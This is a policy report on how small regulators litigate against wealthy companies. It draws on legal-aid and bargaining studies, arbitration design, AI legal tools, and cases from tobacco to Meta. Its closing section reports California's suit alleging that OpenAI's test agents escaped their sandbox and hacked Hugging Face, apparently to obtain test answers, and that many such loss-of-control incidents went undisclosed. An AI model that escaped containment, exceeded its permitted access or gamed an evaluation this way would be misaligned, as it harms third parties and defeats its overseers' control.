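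The district court lawyers were more combative, filing about eight times as many motions before judgment as the housing court lawyers. Of their clients, 81% demanded a jury trial, compared with 18% of the housing court lawyers' clients. But 74% of the district court tenants who were not offered representation also demanded a jury, after legal aid lawyers had helped them fill out forms at a clinic, and most of them still lost their homes. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the threat of a jury trial becomes credible when a lawyer makes it. An AI regulator's power to demand documents may likewise be of little use without staff who can exercise it.

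Greiner and colleagues describe this comparison as speculative. The district court lawyers had written to tenants and chosen cases whose outcome they thought they could change, while the housing court lawyers took tenants who called them. About 90% of landlords in the district court had their own lawyers, and around 60% in the housing court. But an older pair of trials in juvenile courts, by Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972), points the same way. The offer of a lawyer reduced findings of delinquency from 56% to 40% in one court but made no difference in the other, where proceedings were informal and the judge dominated them.

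The Boston result may have come about because people who know to call a legal service can already argue their own case, because the questions were simple, or because the judges helped people who came without a lawyer. If the judges' help was the reason, an adjudicator who asks the questions herself can partly replace a lawyer, which could be useful to a regulator short of lawyers. But she can do harm if she pushes weak settlements. In the housing court, two thirds of the tenants lost their homes, whether they had two hours or 12 hours of a lawyer's time.

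These trials tell us more about the effect of a first lawyer than about the effect of adding lawyers to an existing team. A state attorney general already has lawyers, so the closest comparison is the housing court trial, in which seven times as many lawyer hours had no effect. But that court gave lawyers unusually little to do, and an AI case would probably involve long arguments over evidence. A frontier developer could also respond to a regulator's new lawyers by hiring more of its own, which a landlord owed $2,000 in rent would not do when a tenant finds a lawyer. So the gains in Manhattan probably overstate what the same help would do for a regulator.

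The success of the Manhattan volunteers is more encouraging, because lawyers from another field did well in a court with its own complicated rules under the supervision of a few specialists. An attorney general's office might use its general trial lawyers in an AI case if it had a small permanent team to guide them.

### Settlement in the laboratory

Models of settlement usually assume that two sides with the same information will agree on the likely outcome at trial. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the case file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and delay cost both money. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for a close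 guess.

When the students learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap fell to about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Roles were assigned at random and everyone read the same file, so the students who knew their roles first had evidently read the evidence in a way that favored their own side.

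A similar bias appears among professionals with much more at stake. When Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list comparable school districts, the unions named districts with higher pay than the boards did. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

In an AI dispute, giving both sides the same test logs would reduce disagreement without removing it, because people can read the same file in opposite ways when judging whether a company's statement about risk was reasonable. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked the students to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A regulator could do the same exercise with a colleague who had not worked on the case, and so avoid rejecting a good offer.

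Other experiments vary who pays the lawyers. Coughlan and Plott, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees*, compared the American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyers, with the English rule, under which the loser pays for both. Under the English rule, subjects went to trial less often but spent more when they did. Other laboratory comparisons have found no difference in settlement rates, so the effect on settlement is uncertain.

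The higher spending under the English rule, which makes the loser pay both sides' costs, is the greater danger for a small regulator. In the contest model, a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If the state spends 2 and the developer 98, the state loses 98% of the time and owes 100 when it does, so its expected bill is 98, the amount the developer chose to spend. The developer's expected bill is only 2. Countries that use the English rule usually limit what the winner can recover, and that limit matters more to a regulator with a small budget than the rule itself.

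### Final-offer arbitration

In ordinary arbitration, the arbitrator can award any amount. If the parties expect her to split the difference, each has a reason to exaggerate. If the other side offers $400,000, a state that demands $700,000 would get $550,000, and one that demands $900,000 would get $650,000. Final-offer arbitration is meant to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose a developer admits that it reported an incident late, and only the penalty is in dispute. Each side submits a figure. The arbitrator hears the evidence, privately decides what penalty would be fair, and must then choose whichever figure is closer to it. If the state demands $700,000, the developer offers $400,000 and the arbitrator thinks $500,000 is fair, the arbitrator must choose the developer's figure. If the state had demanded $580,000, its figure would have been closer, and it would have collected $180,000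 more.

Neither side knows what figure the arbitrator will favor. Suppose it follows a bell curve centered on $500,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If both sides care only about the average result, the state's best demand is about $625,000 and the developer's best offer is about $375,000, and each side wins half the time. A cautious state might prefer to demand $525,000. If the developer stays at $375,000, the state now wins 69% of the time but collects about $479,000 on average instead of $500,000.

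Police officers in New Jersey may not strike, and a 1977 law made final-offer arbitration the default when their pay talks failed. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1984), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, found that police unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases. They attributed this to the unions' modest demands, not to arbitrators who favored them. A regulator with only one or two cases a year would probably be cautious too, while the developer, as a repeat player, could take more risk.

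In a laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under ordinary arbitration, using the same distribution of fair awards for each. Supporters of final-offer arbitration expect it to encourage settlement, because each side moves toward the middle and the remaining gap becomes easy to close. Earlier comparisons among American states tended to support this, with fewer pay talks ending in arbitration where the law required final offers, but those states also differed in other ways.

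In experiments, people settled more often when a dispute cost more and, in ordinary arbitration, when the award was harder to predict. Uncertainty makes people who dislike risk more willing to settle, so the vague terms of a new AI law may put more pressure to settle on a small enforcement office than on the developer.

In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), which also draws on New Jersey's records, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl found that hiring a lawyer helped a side whose opponent had none, but that the advantage disappeared when both sides hired one. Going without a lawyer was risky, so both sides paid for one even though neither gained from it.

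Final-offer arbitration has a serious flaw for a regulator that lacks facts, because the state can win no more than it demands. Suppose the state demands $525,000 and the hearing then reveals test results that would justify $900,000. The arbitrator could not award the larger amount, as an ordinary arbitrator could. A law that used this method would need to require the developer to hand over its records before either side chose a figure. The method also suits disputes over money better than disputes over conduct, since the arbitrator cannot combine the state's testing schedule with the developer's rules on access.

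Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 uses final-offer arbitration for bargaining between very unequal parties. If a news publisher and a technology platform cannot agree on payment for news, a panel chooses one side's price. The rules bind only platforms that a minister has designated. While Parliament was debating the law, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week. Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, then signed more than 30 agreements with publishers, and the government designated neither company. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

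No panel ever had to choose an offer, so the Australian case is evidence only about the threat of arbitration. The threat seems to have worked as long as the platforms believed it would be carried out. The dispute was also between private companies over a price, and the government was not a party. A regulator that seeks a penalty has to prove a violation first, and final-offer arbitration does not help with that.

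### AI assistance for legal work

AI might help a small office most if it lets one lawyer do the work of several. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks and randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on retrieved legal sources. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity, which combined quality and speed, rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The gains were especially large for complex work such as analyzing a complaint. Students who used o1-preview introduced some invented material, while those who used Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students with no AI.

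Both tools are now old, and newer models would probably help more. An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, which used GPT-4, found that AI made almost everyone faster and improved the quality of the weakest participants' work most. AI may therefore narrow the gap between two lawyers of different ability, but it may not do the same for two organizations, because the richer one can buy the same tools.

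As a rough estimate from the contest model used earlier, a state with 2 to spend on a claim worth 100 wins 14% of the time. If AI doubles what the state gets for its money but doesn't help the developer, the state's chance rises to 20%. If AI doubles what both sides get, the chance stays at 14%.

The state could still gain from AI where a task has a natural limit. Once a team has read every document that a developer hands over, more readers add little. A large law firm could always read them all, but a team of eight often couldn't. AI might let the small team check every test log against the summary that the company sent to the state. It would do less to close the gap in open-ended work, such as a contest between expert witnesses, where the developer can keep adding analysis. The developer can also use its unreleased models on evidence it already understands, while the state might have to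 rely on a tool sold by the company it is suing or by one of that company's rivals.

Evidence from real lawsuits is less encouraging than the trial. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. People without a lawyer filed 11.3% of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterward. He then looked for signs of AI drafting, such as even sentence lengths and typical AI vocabulary, in a sample of complaints in civil rights and similar cases. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in the others. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and plaintiffs with flagged complaints won no more often.

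This is a comparison, not an experiment. People who use AI may bring weaker cases, the flag can misclassify a complaint, and many recent cases are still open. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI makes it easier to file a weak claim, and that a model that agrees too readily may persuade its user that the claim is strong. He adds that language models write fluent legal prose more reliably than they build an argument from the facts of a case. A regulator's trained lawyers should catch a weak legal argument, but they are as vulnerable as anyone to a tool that confirms what they already believe about the company.

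The gains from AI also depend on how soon each side can use it. Cohen-Sasson observes that litigants took up AI faster than courts, which must satisfy procurement rules and ethical standards. An attorney general's office has similar constraints and must also protect the trade secrets a developer hands over. Until the office approves a tool that can handle such evidence, the developer may be the only side using AI on the most important documents.

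## Case histories of regulators facing richer companies

A regulator facing a richer company, unlike a researcher running an experiment, changes whatever it can with the money, skill and evidence it can gather. Governments have done this against tobacco, software and social media companies. Their cases show what each side spent, how the dispute ended, and sometimes whether the company behaved differently afterward.

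### The state tobacco lawsuits

By the mid-1990s, American smokers had taken more than 350 lawsuits against cigarette makers to trial and lost every one, as Curriden (2026) recounts in *It ‘Far Exceeded Our Wildest Imaginations’*. The companies denied that smoking was dangerous and also argued that smokers had accepted the danger. In 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue. At the first hearing, its attorney general and one private lawyer faced 68 industry lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke*. Texas sued two years later, and its lawyers found an internal industry memo that described the goal of litigation as making plaintiffs spend all their money. When Texas asked for documents, the companies handed over millions of pages, which made the important ones harder to find.

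Mississippi's lawyers avoided the tobacco industry's best defense, that smokers had chosen to smoke. They sued for what the state itself had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The states still had to prove that the companies had acted wrongfully, and Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, considered the states' chances poor.

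Private law firms funded the states' tobacco suits in return for a contingency fee. In Texas, five trial lawyers agreed to fund and run the case for 15% of whatever the state recovered. The firms in Mississippi, Florida and Texas together spent about $50 million of their own money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Suit Lawyers to Get Record $8.1 Billion*.

Much of the evidence came from insiders. A paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson secretly copied thousands of pages showing that executives knew their products were dangerous and sent them to politicians, journalists and Mississippi's attorney general. In March 1996 a smaller company, Liggett, settled with the states and gave them access to many more internal documents.

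Richard Scruggs, one of Mississippi's private lawyers, said the plan was to raise the stakes until the tobacco industry could not risk losing a single case. The contest model predicts that a defendant in that position will fight hard but pay more to settle, and the tobacco companies did both. They paid their lawyers more than $800 million, according to a former Philip Morris executive, and then settled every state case.

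The first deal, in June 1997, would have cost the tobacco industry $368.5 billion over 25 years and put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration. In return the companies wanted limits on their liability, which only Congress could grant. The bill died in the Senate a year later. Some health advocates thought it too lenient, and many Republicans disliked the fees that the states' lawyers stood to earn. By then several states had trial dates, and Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for $36.8 billion in all. The other 46 states settled in November 1998 for $206 billion over 25 years, in a deal that gave the Food and Drug Administration no role. Matt Myers, a health advocate who took part in the talks, said some of his colleagues had wrongly expected that blocking the first deal would send the cases to trial.

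Viscusi and Hersch stress that no trial reached a verdict, so nobody knows whether the states' legal theory was sound. Mississippi nevertheless got more than the damages it had sought, which suggests that the companies paid to remove the risk of a much larger loss.

#### The argument over fees

An arbitration panel set the lawyers' fees for the first three states, and the industry paid them separately from the settlements. The panel started with 10% of what each state received, then multiplied it to reflect the difficulty and risk of the case. Mississippi's lawyers had gone first and got the highest multiplier, 3.5, for a fee of 35%. The three states' lawyers received $8.1 billion, roughly 160 times what they had spent out of pocket. The arbitrator chosen by the industry agreed that the lawyers deserved a great deal, but dissented because he thought fees this large would damage public confidence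 in the courts.

Lawyers' fees for all states in the tobacco litigation later passed $15 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that taxpayers bore the cost even though the industry paid, because the companies must have allowed for the fees when they decided what to offer the states. That is plausible, but a state that couldn't afford to sue would have received nothing. Several states tried to pay less. The Christian Science Monitor's *Texas-Size Lawyers' Fees Rankle in State Tobacco Suit* reported that a Florida judge had rejected a 25% fee and that Maryland's senate had voted to cut its lawyer's fee by about half. The Congressional Research Service's *Attorneys' Fees in the State Tobacco Litigation Cases* explains that some contracts already set fees on a sliding scale based on the time spent and whether a trial had begun.

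Dan Morales, the Texas attorney general who brought the state's case, went to prison after falsifying and backdating contracts to steer hundreds of millions of dollars in legal fees to a friend. Several state legislatures later barred their attorneys general from hiring private lawyers on these terms.

A contingency fee works only if the expected award is large. Under California's SB 53, a firm working for 20% of the award would earn at most $200,000 from a single violation, far less than the cost of a technical trial. Private firms would probably take an AI case only if it involved many violations, or if the state sued under general consumer law.

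#### What changed afterward

The 1998 settlement banned cartoons in cigarette advertising and any marketing aimed at young people. *The Master Settlement Agreement*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a permanent center that monitors the companies and represents the states in disputes over payments. It reports that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The settlement probably contributed, since the payments raised cigarette prices and young people smoke less when prices rise. Over the same years, though, states raised their own tobacco taxes, cities banned smoking indoors, and many teenagers took up e-cigarettes.

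The states kept their side of the tobacco settlements less well than the companies did. Texas has received $15.8 billion and spent $6.1 million of it on anti-smoking programs. In fiscal year 2026, the states together will spend 3.4% of their $21.7 billion in tobacco revenue on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*.

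According to Derthick, critics also complained that the two sides had made public policy in private to serve their own interests. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the settlement payments work like a tax of 40 cents a pack that no legislature voted on. To share in the money, states had to pass laws that made new cigarette companies pay as well, even if they had done nothing wrong. This protected the established companies from cheaper competition. A group settlement between states and the largest AI developers could harm smaller developers in the same way if its terms became a condition for entering the market.

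### Philip Morris against Uruguay

Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette pack and limited each brand to a single version, which ended the sale of varieties such as "light". In 2010 Philip Morris International challenged both rules in arbitration under an investment treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland. The company's yearly sales, including excise taxes, were larger than Uruguay's economy, and the government at first considered relaxing the rules.

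Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, then helped pay for Uruguay's defense through the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The money allowed Uruguay to hire a specialist law firm in Washington. The World Health Organization and its regional office for the Americas supplied written submissions on the evidence behind the two rules, giving Uruguay scientific expertise that it did not have to buy.

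In July 2016 three arbitrators rejected all of Philip Morris's claims against Uruguay, with one dissenting in part. The company had argued that Uruguay adopted its tobacco packaging rules without studying whether they would work. The majority held that a country with limited technical and economic resources could rely on the evidence gathered under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. A small AI regulator could make the same argument if it based its requirements on a recognized international body of research. It would then only have to defend how it applied that research.

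Uruguay spent about $10.3 million defending itself against Philip Morris, which spent about $16.9 million. The tribunal ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs and to cover the arbitrators' fees, which left Uruguay and its donors to pay about $3.3 million. The company was claiming only about $22 million by the end, so a government considering only money might have given in early. The order on costs came after six years, so Uruguay needed donors to help pay for its defense while the case was going on.

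Philip Morris obeyed the rules during the dispute and withdrew seven of its 13 varieties from sale. Uruguay kept both rules after the award and later also required plain packaging.

Donor support is limited by the foundation's choice of which governments and causes to help. The advisory centers for trade and investment disputes are meant to make such help permanent and less dependent on one donor's interests. An AI regulator whose defense was funded by a charity could also be accused of acting for that charity, especially if the charity had campaigned for the law at issue.

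### The technical committee at Microsoft

The US Justice Department had enough money to fight Microsoft in court, but its lawyers lacked the technical expertise to enforce the resulting settlement by themselves. The department and a group of states sued in 1998 and proved at trial that the company had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. The two sides settled in 2001, and a federal judge approved most of the settlement as a consent decree in 2002. To enforce the decree, the government had to know what was happening inside Windows, which had tens of millions of lines of code.

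The decree therefore created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the members, their staff and their offices, including space at its own headquarters. The committee could read the source code, interview employees and look into complaints from other companies. But its members could not testify in court, and the government could not use their findings as evidence. If the committee found a violation, the government's lawyers had to prove it with their own evidence.

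The committee's most useful work concerned protocols, the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges data with Microsoft's server software. The decree required Microsoft to license them to competitors, who needed accurate documentation to use them. The committee's engineers tested the documents against the software's behavior and found so many faults that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the material, which took hundreds of its employees. The decree was due to expire in 2007 but stayed in force until May 2011, largely because the documentation was late.

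Without its own engineers, the government would have had to weigh Microsoft's assurances against its rivals' complaints. But the committee could not strengthen the settlement, which nine states had refused to sign because they thought it too weak. Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers when the decree ended. A monitor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but the regulator has to ask for the right ones.

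The European Commission tried something similar in its 2004 decision against Microsoft, which called for a trustee with independent access to the company's documents, staff and source code, at Microsoft's expense. In 2007 an EU court upheld most of the decision but struck out this part, because the Commission had no legal basis for giving its investigative powers to an outsider or for making the company pay. The Commission could still hire its own technical advisers, and in 2008 it fined Microsoft €899 million for charging unreasonable prices for the information it had to share. A court later cut the fine to €860 million. To have a developer pay for a monitor, the AI Office would probably need either the developer's agreement or a clear rule that allows it.

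In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His 2025 remedy bars exclusive distribution contracts and requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors for six years. It also creates a technical committee to advise on matters that a judge would struggle to settle alone, such as how to protect users' identities in the shared data. Members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics or privacy. They cannot have worked for Google or its competitors in the six months before they join, or do so for a year after they leave. These periods are short by the standards of conflict-of-interest rules, but longer ones might have excluded most of the people who understand the systems.

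Google appealed in January 2026, and the committee's record is too short to judge. It is starting under worse conditions than the Microsoft committee did, because Google is still trying to overturn the order it is obeying, whereas Microsoft had agreed to its decree.

### Nigeria and the threat to leave

Nigeria's competition authority and data-protection agency spent 38 months investigating WhatsApp's privacy policy. In July 2024 the competition authority fined WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, $220 million after finding that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and given them less control over it than it gave Europeans. Meta's revenue that year, about $165 billion, was several times the budget of Nigeria's federal government.

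The agency's lack of access to Meta's systems mattered less than it usually would, because the central evidence was a published policy that anyone could compare with the European version. An AI regulator could use this method to enforce some duties, for example by checking whether a developer gives users in one country fewer protections than users elsewhere. It would not work for in-house testing, which leaves no public document to compare.

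Meta appealed, and a specialized tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, nine months after the decision. The tribunal also ordered Meta to pay $35,000 toward the cost of the investigation. Two other Nigerian agencies had imposed penalties of $37.5 million over advertising and $32.8 million over data protection, which brought the total to about $290 million.

Meta then said in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. The competition authority called this an attempt to turn the public against it. Many small Nigerian businesses sell through these services, so a shutdown would have hurt them quickly, while the harm from the privacy violations was harder to see. Meta left WhatsApp, the service the fine concerned, out of its warning. The services stayed open, and in October 2025 Meta and the data-protection agency told a court in Abuja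 that they had settled the $32.8 million case. There is little public evidence of whether Meta now handles Nigerians' data differently.

A threat to leave is believable when the company earns little in the country and users would miss the product. AI developers can make such a threat even more easily, because they can hold back their next model without leaving. Meta did this in the European Union in 2024, when it withheld a model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. A small state that acts alone is the most exposed. California and the EU are less exposed, because their markets are too large for most developers to abandon.

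### Ireland and the uncollected fines

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their main regulator under EU privacy law. Its budget was about €28 million in 2024, up from about €2 million ten years earlier but still roughly what Meta took in every hour and a half. The commission gained strong legal powers in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

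The money and the new powers led to very large fines but did not make the process quick. The table lists six of the largest fines.

| Company and subject | Inquiry or complaint began | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | September 2021 | €225 million |
| Instagram, children's data | September 2020 | September 2022 | €405 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, consent to personalized ads | May 2018 | January 2023 | €390 million |
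| Facebook, transfers of data to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| LinkedIn, data used for ads | August 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million |
| TikTok, transfers of data to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million |

These cases took more than three and a half years on average. Some of the delay came from the companies. When the commission moved to stop Facebook's data transfers to the US in 2020, Facebook challenged the procedure in the Irish High Court and lost about eight months later. Other European regulators can object to a draft decision, which added more time but also made the fines larger. The commission had proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national regulators, required it to raise the amount. A regulator that is cautious because it fears losing in court may therefore benefit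 from review by other regulators who will not have to defend the decision.

By the start of 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Under Irish law a company doesn't have to pay until a court confirms the fine, which can't happen while an appeal is pending. The appeals have been slow because several depend on questions for the EU's highest court. In February 2026, more than four years after WhatsApp was fined, that court decided only that WhatsApp was entitled to challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in the fine.

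Ireland's experience is the reverse of the IRS's with large corporations. Its fines have mostly survived so far, but the companies have kept the money. The European Commission avoids this problem in competition cases by making companies pay, or provide a bank guarantee, while they appeal. A legislature could add the same rule to an AI law at almost no cost to the regulator.

The decisions did change some conduct. Meta twice changed its legal justification for personalized ads in 2023, then asked European users to either accept tracking or pay for a version without ads. Regulators disputed whether that choice was lawful. Facebook never had to stop its data transfers to the US, because the delay let it continue them until a new agreement between the EU and the US gave them a legal basis, two months after the decision.

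### The 2026 settlement over teenagers and social media

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay a large group of US states and territories up to $17 billion over ten years and to change how Facebook and Instagram treat teenagers. The states had accused it of designing the apps to be addictive, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied this and admitted no wrongdoing.

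Meta had a net income of $60 billion in 2025 on revenue of over $200 billion, according to News From The States. Nebraska's attorney general says his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on any given day. He told Bloomberg Law that his whole office would fit into a corner of one floor of the Texas or California attorney general's office (*States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*, 2025).

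The states narrowed the resource gap with Meta by working together. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* describes an investigation that nearly every attorney general joined from 2021. Top Class Actions (2025) reported that Meta later asked for more than a dozen separate trials, and that the states replied this would mean years of continuous litigation. Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, took the federal case to trial for the whole group. The shared trial greatly helped the small states, which could not have staffed their own.

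They also won the preliminary arguments. Meta failed to have the case dismissed in 2024, to win without a trial in June 2026, and to stop the trial that August by appealing under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post (California Attorney General, 2026). In other cases that March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable the next day (Mondaq, *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, 2026). The trial in Oakland began on August 18, and Meta settled eight days later.

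#### The money

Officials gave totals for the guaranteed payments ranging from $12.1 billion to $12.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), mostly because they included different payments. Clyde & Co's *Meta’s Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement* (2026) lists $11.66 billion for the states and $75 million for their legal and investigation costs. The Greek news site Anatoli reports another $459 million for 46 states over an older privacy scandal, in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica gathered Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Together these come to $12.19 billion, the total Connecticut's attorney general gave. The highest total probably includes Texas, which signed a separate agreement. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) counts that agreement toward a total of about $18 billion.

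The guaranteed payments are about $1.2 billion a year, or 2% of Meta's 2025 net income. According to Anatoli, the states had sought up to $200 billion in penalties, so even the full $17 billion is less than 9% of that maximum. But the $75 million for costs alone would pay for California's SB 53 enforcement team for more than 30 years.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement with Meta and may receive much more per resident than California. A judge added $567 million to the jury's $375 million, so New Mexico would receive $942 million, or more than $400 per resident. California will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), which is about $40 to $55 per resident. But the New Mexico judgment also covers child exploitation, and California's money is much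 more certain because Meta is appealing that judgment.

#### The terms and the auditor

The agreement gets stricter, and costs Meta more, if its competitors accept similar terms.

| | From the start | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Default block at night | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
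| Payments to the states | $11.66 billion | A further $5.02 billion |

Parents can lift the limit and the block. Meta must also hide "like" counts from teenagers, mute notifications during school hours and offer a feed not personalized by an algorithm. The conditional terms are apparently meant to limit the competitive harm to Meta if its rivals hold out, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). An AI developer would raise the same competitive objection to, say, longer safety testing before release, and a regulator could answer it with a similar clause. The drawback is that competitors then decide how strict the terms become.

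The states and Meta will jointly choose an independent auditor, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. A committee of up to six attorney general offices represents the states. The auditor may see raw data and internal documents, interview staff, and report concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see the data.

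Some terms will be much easier to audit than others. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which the auditor can check by counting. Meta must also maintain and improve its existing safety measures, and the auditor and the company could argue for years about whether it has. The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, keeps the personalized feed as the default, and allows individuals and school districts to continue their own lawsuits.

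A federal judge approved the agreement the day it was announced, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Meta has six months to introduce the daily limit and a year to distinguish children, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy, so the first real test of compliance will come in 2027.

#### The states' private lawyers

Many of the states used outside firms, as they had against the tobacco companies. The law firm Edelson represented the District of Columbia, New Hampshire, Puerto Rico, Utah and Vermont in the Meta case (Edelson 2026). Bloomberg Law found that the firm typically works for 20% of the recovery. New Mexico hired Motley Rice, which had worked on the tobacco cases, for a fee that starts at 20% of the first $50 million and falls to 5% of anything above $250 million. If the judgment stands, Motley Rice could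 ask for $67.1 million, about 7% of the total, according to Mike Scarcella of Reuters.

Flat rates can be much more generous. Texas hired two law firms for a lawsuit over facial-recognition data, which Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The firms billed the state $136 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). One firm had worked about 28,000 hours and the other had worked half as many, so the fees came to more than $3,000 an hour.

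A law firm paid a share of the settlement has little reason to bargain over conduct. Texas settled with Google in 2025 for $1.38 billion without requiring any change in the company's practices, and the state's outside firm could earn up to $371 million. Company lawyers also complain that law firms design cases and offer them to attorneys general, so the prospect of a fee determines which companies the states pursue. An attorney general can reduce this problem by keeping control of the settlement talks. The firm's contract could also reward changes in conduct. The tobacco arbitrators set a precedent when they cited advertising restrictions and programs against youth smoking among their reasons for awarding large fees.

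### Why these cases are a poor sample

Most disputes between regulators and rich companies never become famous, and those that do tend to be unusually large. After the tobacco settlement, business groups feared a wave of similar lawsuits against other industries. Nine years later, the ABA Journal reported that the largest settlement the attorneys general had reached since then was $484 million, about 0.2% of the tobacco total. Cases that a regulator dropped, or never dared to bring, leave few records. A list of famous cases therefore makes outside lawyers, donors and technical committees look more successful than they probably are.

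Several changes usually came at once, so it is also hard to tell which one made the difference. In the tobacco cases, the states gained money, leaked documents, a new legal theory and public support within about three years. A newspaper poll found that a third of Texans backed their state's lawsuit in 1996 and nearly three quarters did a year later. Uruguay received money and scientific help, and it also had a strong case. Before Meta settled with the states, it had lost two jury trials, and several governments were moving to restrict children's use of social media.

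Comparing one company's disputes with different regulators helps a little, since the company's wealth and lawyers stay much the same. Nigeria's tribunal issued a final ruling within nine months of Meta's fine, while Meta's WhatsApp fine in Ireland was still in court after more than four years. Ireland's regulator had more money and a much larger market behind it, so the rules on appeals probably explain more of the difference than the budgets do. But two cases involving different laws and evidence can suggest this explanation but not prove it.

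## Disputes between regulators and AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The best-known disputes with tobacco, software and social media companies took years to finish. Most AI disputes are only months old, and few have produced a ruling. California's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, best shows the problem of a regulator that lacks facts. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, 2026.

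### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI arose from an incident in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without human direction, escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

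OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) called for an explanation on behalf of 15 states. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He sued about seven weeks later.

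The California Attorney General was dissatisfied with OpenAI's response to his subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the response as a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company has made only 27 of those incidents public and has refused to give details of all of them.

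A regulator that gets inadequate answers to a subpoena can ask a court to enforce it. California instead sued OpenAI, which allows it to seek discovery on the whole case. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the suit could lead to an order to improve monitoring and safeguards, and to a fuller account of what happened. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could leave much of that account hidden.

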